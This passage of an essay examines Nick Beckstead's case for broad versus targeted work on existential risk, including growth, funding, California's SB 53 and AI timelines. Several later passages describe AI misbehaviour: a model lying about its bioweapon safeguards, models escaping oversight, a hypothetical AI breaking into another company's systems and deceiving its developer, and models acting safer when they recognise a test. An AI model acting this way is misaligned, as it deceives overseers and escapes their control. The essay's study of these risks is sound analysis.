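With an expected future of only 10 million years, the same reduction adds about five weeks. Speeding up the whole world by a year is also hard. If the world economy grows by 3 percent annually, it would require making the economy about 3 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, which is far beyond what any charity could do. A targeted project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth as much as speeding up the world by 100 years.

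The sign is uncertain too. Beckstead says he is open to someone else's calculation showing that a one-year speed-up would cost 100 expected years.

In the 2017 interview, Beckstead explained that whether faster progress is good or bad depends on the type of risk. Some risks accumulate every year that humanity remains in a dangerous state. For example, once several countries have large nuclear arsenals, each year brings some chance of war, so it is better to get through that period quickly. He calls others "step risks", which arise when humanity reaches a certain stage, such as by inventing a dangerous technology. Reaching that stage sooner doesn't avoid these risks, and it may leave less time to prepare.

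Suppose a dangerous period would normally last 100 years, with a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and end with a new technology that carries a one-time risk of 5 percent. Faster growth shortens the period to 90 years, which removes about one percentage point of risk. But if losing ten years of preparation raises the one-time risk from 5 to 6 percent, the benefit disappears. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest effect on preparedness can cancel the benefit of a large increase in speed.

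In his 2016 talk, Wiblin uses the Soviet Union as an example of growth creating danger. The country industrialized extremely quickly from the late 1920s to the late 1940s. Millions of people moved from unproductive farm work to factories, and health and education improved. But industrialization also made Stalin much more powerful and allowed the country to build nuclear weapons soon after the United States. Wiblin thinks growth clearly helps against natural disasters, since richer societies can develop vaccines faster or deflect asteroids. But he estimates that human-made risks are probably 10 or 100 times greater, and growth helps people create those risks as well as solve them.

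Beckstead still guesses that faster growth is good overall. He thinks people in prosperous societies tend to be more peaceful and more willing to compromise, and he finds partial support for this in Benjamin Friedman's book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. He and Wiblin agree, though, that some broad goals are safer than growth, because it is harder to see how greater concern for others, better forecasting or more competent bureaucracies would make a catastrophe more likely.

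### Beckstead's disagreement with Cowen

In *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that society should maximize the sustainable rate of economic growth while respecting human rights. He agrees with Beckstead that future well-being counts as much as present well-being, and his argument relies on compounding. An extra percentage point of growth every year for a century would make people more than two and a half times as rich as they would otherwise be.

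Beckstead told Wiblin that he disagrees with Cowen about the shape of progress. He expects an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off as humanity approaches the limits of what is possible. If progress were exponential forever, a faster start would leave everyone richer at every later date. On an S-curve, people 20 million years from now would be about equally well off either way, and faster growth would only have brought them to the plateau sooner. It matters much more whether they reach a good plateau. Beckstead would agree with Cowen much more if "sustainable" meant avoiding self-destruction and managing the major technological transitions well, rather than mainly protecting the environment.

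Cowen largely accepts that broader meaning. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said that growth that falls to zero isn't sustainable, so his rule already covers survival. He also said that growth and stability usually go together. In his view, poor societies are easily conquered, and if the United States stopped growing, it would have less money for science that could protect the world from asteroids, and many free countries might collapse. Earlier drafts of *Stubborn Attachments* discussed existential risk at much greater length, but he cut that material because other authors had covered it, not because he had changed his mind.

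Wiblin objected that people already have a strong incentive to increase growth because they make money from it, so someone who wanted civilization to last could probably find a better use of their time. He also suggested that stability may require only enough growth to keep people hopeful. Cowen replied that growth was well below its past rate and that too many people had become complacent about innovation. His reply is a reasonable defense of growth as a national policy, but it doesn't show that an altruist with limited money should fund growth over work on a neglected danger.

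The larger disagreement is about how long humanity will last. Cowen thinks humanity will most likely have a population of around 10 billion and survive for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If so, there may be no long plateau, and the speed of growth over the next few centuries affects a large share of all future lives. Even a small chance of the enormous future Beckstead describes would change the calculation, if one accepts his way of weighing small probabilities.

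### A break-even rule

A simple rule, offered here as an illustration, shows what someone would need to know to choose between two projects that cost the same. Suppose a dangerous scenario has probability *p*. Targeted work reduces the chance of extinction by *t* if that scenario occurs and does nothing otherwise. Broad work reduces it by *b* whatever happens. Targeted work is better when

p × t > b.

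For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone develops a certain kind of weapon this century, and a targeted project would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 if they did. The project's expected reduction in extinction risk is 1 in 10,000. A broad project that reduced the risk by 1 in 20,000 in every scenario would be half as good. But if the chance of the weapon were only 2 percent, the targeted project's expected reduction would fall to 1 in 50,000, and the broad project would be two and a half times as good. The two projects are equally good when the chance is 5 percent.

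The same rule works for other trajectory changes if *t* and *b* stand for fractions of the future's value instead of reductions in risk. The rule leaves out proximate benefits, which often favor broad work, and any harm the targeted project might do outside its scenario. Because returns diminish, *t* and *b* must describe what the next dollar would achieve, not the average dollar, which is why Ord's point about funding matters here.

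None of the three inputs is well known. Experts can at least argue about *p* by examining a particular technology. Estimating *t* is harder, because nobody can observe how often a precaution prevents extinction. Estimating *b* is hardest, because it adds up ripple effects through every possible future, and people dispute even whether it is positive for economic growth. An altruist can reject a targeted project because its scenario is too unlikely, but to show that a broad project is better, they also need reason to think that *b* is positive and large enough.

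## How the choice has been applied to effective altruism and AI

Donors had to choose between broad and targeted work without knowing any of these inputs. *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Beckstead, 2014) contains highlights of an early email discussion about how to do so. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Yudkowsky worked on the risks of AI.

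Beckstead suggested, only as toy examples, that bad management of climate change or a somewhat flawed AI might leave the future 1 percent worse forever. Karnofsky replied that placing great value on a 1 percent improvement seems to favor "broad empowerment", and he mentioned the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Beckstead agreed that caring more about trajectory changes supports giving broad empowerment more weight relative to avoiding doomsday.

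Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how bed nets could make the long-term future 1 percent better, and whether he thought a 1 percent more prosperous Earth would settle 1 percent more of space. Karnofsky guessed that a better Earth might handle the arrival of radically new technology slightly better, but said he hadn't thought about it much and didn't feel strongly. He was right to hedge, because on the S-curve that Beckstead expects, a slightly richer Earth would mostly level off a little sooner.

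Karnofsky also said that he reached most of the same conclusions by valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the world's population. Beckstead first thought that disaster shelters would obviously be a waste of money on this view, but then he checked. With 10 billion people alive, preventing extinction would count as saving 50 billion lives. A $1 billion shelter that removed a thousandth of a 1 percent risk would save

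50 billion × 1% × 1/1,000 = 500,000 lives

in expectation, at $2,000 each. Beckstead doubted that real shelters would do this well, but he withdrew his claim. The calculation shows that targeted work can look attractive without a future of trillions of years, which makes it less dependent on the small chances of enormous value that trouble his dissertation. It still depends on a guess about how much the shelter would help.

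Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for concentrating on AI. He reasoned that if machine superintelligence is largely inevitable, nearly all our effects on the far future must come from how we affect its development. Someone had told him that the ripple effects of bed nets would improve that development more than direct work on AI risk would. He found this implausible, though he admitted that people understand ripple effects poorly.

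Muehlhauser's argument identifies the event that matters most, but not the best way to influence it. Better schools and calmer international relations would also affect how people develop superintelligence. In the break-even rule, his premise puts the probability of the scenario close to 1, but it doesn't determine how much broad or targeted work would help.

### Beckstead's change of mind

In November 2013 Beckstead still gave mostly broad advice. A philanthropist had asked him and Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, what they would do with unlimited money. In *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, Beckstead and Shulman (2013) named five causes to investigate first. Four were broad: looser immigration rules, organizations that help donors do more good, better forecasting, and research into how to make science more reliable.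 They thought better forecasting could improve preparation for many problems, and that more reliable science would help policymakers see what researchers actually know.

The fifth cause was global catastrophic risk, including the risk from advanced AI. They thought this cause had an unusually clear connection with long-run outcomes and estimated that, apart from climate change, it received only about 0.1 percent of foundation spending.

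By 2017 Beckstead increasingly favored targeted approaches. He told Wiblin that his views had changed more clearly than his work had. He said his dissertation and his job at the Future of Humanity Institute were already toward the targeted end, and that promoting effective altruism was somewhere between broad and targeted.

Beckstead's main reason was that the arguments about AI had survived years of debate. He had been waiting for better-informed people to reveal a "secret argument" that AI was less important than it seemed, but he never heard one. He had also become more confident that people can anticipate some outcomes and prepare for them. Finally, like Ord, he thought broad causes were less neglected.

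The lack of a rebuttal is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*, another conversation with Wiblin, Beckstead explained why machine learning researchers had been slow to take up AI safety. Researchers in the field prefer empirical results, and much of the reasoning behind safety work isn't "shaped like a machine learning paper", so it can strike them as pseudoscience. If they ignored the case for this reason, many of them never looked for its flaws.

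Beckstead also came to trust unpopular arguments more. Around 2013 he had advised people to think twice if they could persuade only a small and unusual group. By 2018 he thought such groups were right more often than he used to believe. He may be correct, but this view makes it easier to keep any unusual belief, including a mistaken one.

Beckstead regretted not having backed AI work sooner. He thought that money spent early on building the field would have done more good than the last dollars effective altruists will spend. While writing his dissertation, he had worked on global poverty, partly because betting on a small chance of an enormous benefit "felt a little bit crazy", and partly because he hoped a larger effective altruism movement would eventually help with existential risk. Wiblin observed in 2018 that the movement had shifted distinctly toward long-term causes since 2012. That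 shift fits Beckstead's hope and may be a case of fairly broad work leading to targeted work later, but nobody knows what the same effort would have achieved if he and others had put it into AI from the start.

Beckstead continued to value broad work. In 2017 he still liked the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, and he wanted pundits and governments to make precise predictions that others could check. For a young altruist choosing a career, he ranked improving political judgment and decision-making just behind AI and biosecurity, alongside jobs in effective altruism. He also thought someone could plausibly hold that well-functioning institutions in powerful countries matter most. He attributed disagreement on this to different views about how large the catastrophic risks are, how far people can reduce them, and how well the future would go without a catastrophe.

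### His influence on funders and careers

Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014. In 2017 he was spending most of his time on grants for biology and for the effective altruism community. The largest science grants went to Target Malaria, which works on genetically altering mosquitoes to eliminate malaria, to Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and to a neuroscience laboratory at MIT. None of these science grants obviously applies the ideas in his dissertation.

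According to *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* (2020), Beckstead later oversaw a substantial part of Open Philanthropy's research and grants on global catastrophic risks. In November 2021 he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation and ran its Future Fund, according to the EA Forum. He resigned with the rest of the Future Fund team a year later, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

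These jobs gave Beckstead direct influence over grants, but it is harder to establish whether his ideas changed funders' priorities. When he and Shulman published their advice in 2013, Cari Tuna of the foundation Good Ventures commented that it sounded much like what her foundation was already attempting with GiveWell, in the partnership that became Open Philanthropy. Shulman replied that the overlap was to be expected, because the two groups shared information and intellectual communities, and Beckstead had worked at GiveWell. Beckstead also told Wiblin that he still mostly agreed with an Open Philanthropy ranking that put AI and biosecurity first among catastrophic risks. Neither exchange shows that his ideas caused the agreement.

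He could also influence people's careers. He was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then included 80,000 Hours, and he gave listeners specific career advice in both interviews. He wanted more people to work full time on one part of a problem, and fewer to treat it as a side project or focus on earning money to donate. He recommended technical AI safety, AI strategy, biosecurity and government.

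His model for a government career was Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Under Matheny, IARPA began asking what would happen if another country acquired the technology from each new project, and whether the United States could prepare defenses. Each answer concerns a specific danger, even though the same questions apply to any technology.

Beckstead doubted that AI and biosecurity could make good use of very large numbers of people, unlike Teach for America, which trains many graduates for one standard job. He thought the useful roles in AI safety were specialized and hard to get, and he agreed with Wiblin that amateurs could do harm. A donor and a career adviser may therefore choose differently between broad and targeted work. The best use of the next dollar might be a targeted AI project that has no place for most of the people who want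 to help. Some of those people could do more in a broad cause.

### From grants to legislation

After FTX collapsed, Beckstead worked as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. He then co-founded and became chief executive of the Secure AI Project, which advocates policies to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the project as one of three sponsors of a California bill on frontier AI, meaning the largest and most powerful systems.

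The bill applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. The bill defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All developers covered by the bill must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The bill also protects employees who report serious dangers.

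Opponents won several concessions. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed the definition of a critical incident. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before, signed this one on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

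The sponsorship is good evidence that Beckstead's organization promoted the law, but it does not show which clauses the organization shaped or whether the bill would have passed without its support.

### Four kinds of AI work

The classification by paths and steps from the previous section also works within AI. The placements below are rough judgments.

| Work | Paths | Steps on each path | Type |
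|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known failure in a model | Few | Few | Narrow and direct |
| Passing an AI safety law | Several | Many | Fairly narrow and indirect |
| Training safety researchers | Many within AI | Many | Broad within AI and indirect |
| Building AI tools for forecasting or collective decisions | Many, including outside AI | Many | Broad and indirect |

*What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives an example of an AI system failure. Developers place controls on a system to stop it from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and in routine testing they catch it lying about how well the controls work. They could try to find the cause, retrain the system and test it again. Those few steps could make the model safer, but improving the far future would take more, because the fix would also have to work on more capable models and other companies would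 have to adopt it.

A disclosure law like SB 53 needs more people to cooperate. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no safety standard, so its effect depends on whether developers assess those risks honestly, whether outsiders notice weaknesses in the plans, and whether anyone then makes the companies improve.

Congress could also close all these paths at once. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft that would let the federal government block dangerous models but would override state AI laws. The federal power might be worth more than what California would lose, but the paths through the state law are still far from independent.

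Training researchers is a way to prepare for AI problems that nobody can yet identify, because a good researcher can move from one problem to another. But the researcher must then find a suitable job, discover something useful and persuade developers to use it. Beckstead said in 2018 that few effective altruists worked on technical safety at OpenAI or DeepMind, and that these jobs were hard to get.

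Forecasting tools could help with wars, pandemics and AI if they are accurate and officials act on the results. When Wiblin asked whether this work was too indirect, Beckstead said people could apply Tetlock's methods directly to questions about AI and biosecurity. Forecasting would then have fewer ways to improve the future, but they would be more direct.

### Resilience or rules for developers?

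Recent proposals still divide into broad and targeted ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined other advocacy groups in a letter to the US Senate in September, after a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. The signatories asked for binding government safety standards and for mandatory independent evaluations, which California had dropped from its bill. They also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. These measures are targeted because they concern what a small number of companies do with their most advanced systems.

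Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that managing AI risks takes a wider set of defenses than alignment alone, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They call resilience the most neglected part of managing these risks and want it to become central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, making one company's model safe would not protect anyone from the misuse of another.

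The idea is older than their article. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) noted that many existing approaches involve identifying dangerous capabilities and then changing how companies develop or release them. It recommended that society also get better at adapting to AI once it has spread.

In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for US critical infrastructure, where they think companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Preparing operators to run a power grid without its AI is broad in that it makes the grid safer whether the AI breaks down, makes mistakes or comes under attack, but narrow in that it protects only that sector.

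Kapoor and colleagues reverse the usual argument from neglect, which Ord used to favor targeted work over broad work in general, and use it to favor resilience over alignment. Both claims could be true, because preparing for AI failures may be one of the broad causes that get little attention. These proposals overlap with Beckstead's concerns, but none relies on the value of the far future, and they are not evidence that his argument persuaded anyone.

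### How timelines change the choice

Suppose a broad program to improve education or government takes 20 years to pay off, and a targeted AI project takes two. If both finish before the decisive choices about AI, the broad program would reduce existential risk by 3 in 10,000 and the targeted project by 1 in 10,000. Let *q* be the chance that those choices come within 20 years, and ignore the chance that they come within two. The broad program is better when

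(1 − q) × 3 > 1,

which means when *q* is below two-thirds. At 50 percent, its expected reduction in risk is 1.5 in 10,000. At 90 percent it is only 0.3 in 10,000.

Targeted work can also come at the wrong time. A method for correcting today's models may be useless for very different systems 30 years from now. If the targeted project's results lose all their value after 20 years, the project is worth *q* rather than 1, and the broad program is better whenever *q* is below three-quarters. These figures are invented, but they show why expectations about AI can matter more than a large difference in how much the two projects would achieve.

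Beckstead told Wiblin in 2017 that very powerful AI within a couple of decades was not his main guess, but that the possibility was important to consider. With the invented figures, *q* would then be below one-half and the slow program would be the better choice. He still favored targeted work, which is consistent if he thought it was so neglected that an extra dollar would be much more effective. He also considered speed in his career advice. He suggested a residency at Google's AI laboratory partly because it was quicker than a doctorate, and warned that new undergraduates might be too late to help Target Malaria.

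Kapoor and colleagues describe two opposing views of how fast AI will change society. Many heads of AI companies predict a century of progress in only a few years. If they are right, a 20-year program started now would almost certainly finish too late. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. If that is right, reforms that take many years could still influence how society uses AI.

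An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, found that in many safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One sepsis-detection tool that hospitals adopted had seemed highly accurate in earlier tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give institutions good reason to adopt AI slowly. But if US infrastructure is already coming to depend on AI, as Pendleton and colleagues maintain, caution does not always slow adoption.

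Slow adoption also offers little protection against a model that causes harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The letter to the Senate mentions loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. This danger depends on how quickly capabilities improve inside a few companies, so targeted work on those companies has a clear advantage.

Broad work can take less than 20 years, however. An operator might install a manual backup for an AI system within months, while a targeted treaty could take decades to negotiate. Shulman's comments on the 2013 advice suggest another reason to support projects with different lead times. He reported that leading AI researchers' median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI fell well within the century, but he recommended giving more weight than they did to the chance that it would arrive surprisingly early or late.

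### Can anyone tell whether AI safety work is succeeding?

Beckstead acknowledged in 2017 that progress on AI risk is harder to judge than progress on something like malaria eradication. He could not yet say how most of his own grants had turned out.

There is now more to observe, including the incidents that prompted the letter to the Senate. These incidents show that some of the dangers are real, but their number is a poor measure of progress. It could rise because models have become less safe, more people use them, or companies report more incidents.

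California's law should provide some data, because from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. But most of the law's incident categories require that someone has already suffered harm. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers, injuring nobody and doing less than $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to report this only if the system had also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The summaries may therefore omit many of the near misses that researchers could learn the most from.

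Testing successive models could give faster feedback, but a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half the tests, its measured failure rate is 5 percent. A newer model with the same tendencies that recognizes 90 percent of the tests would have a measured failure rate of 1 percent, although it would be no safer in use.

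Some broad work is easier to measure than targeted AI work, which often has no clear measure of success. Forecasters, for example, find out whether their predictions came true, and in 2013 Tetlock's team was winning a tournament in which IARPA compared forecasting methods. But a forecasting tournament measures only accuracy, and its organizers would still have to find out whether better forecasts lead governments to make better decisions.
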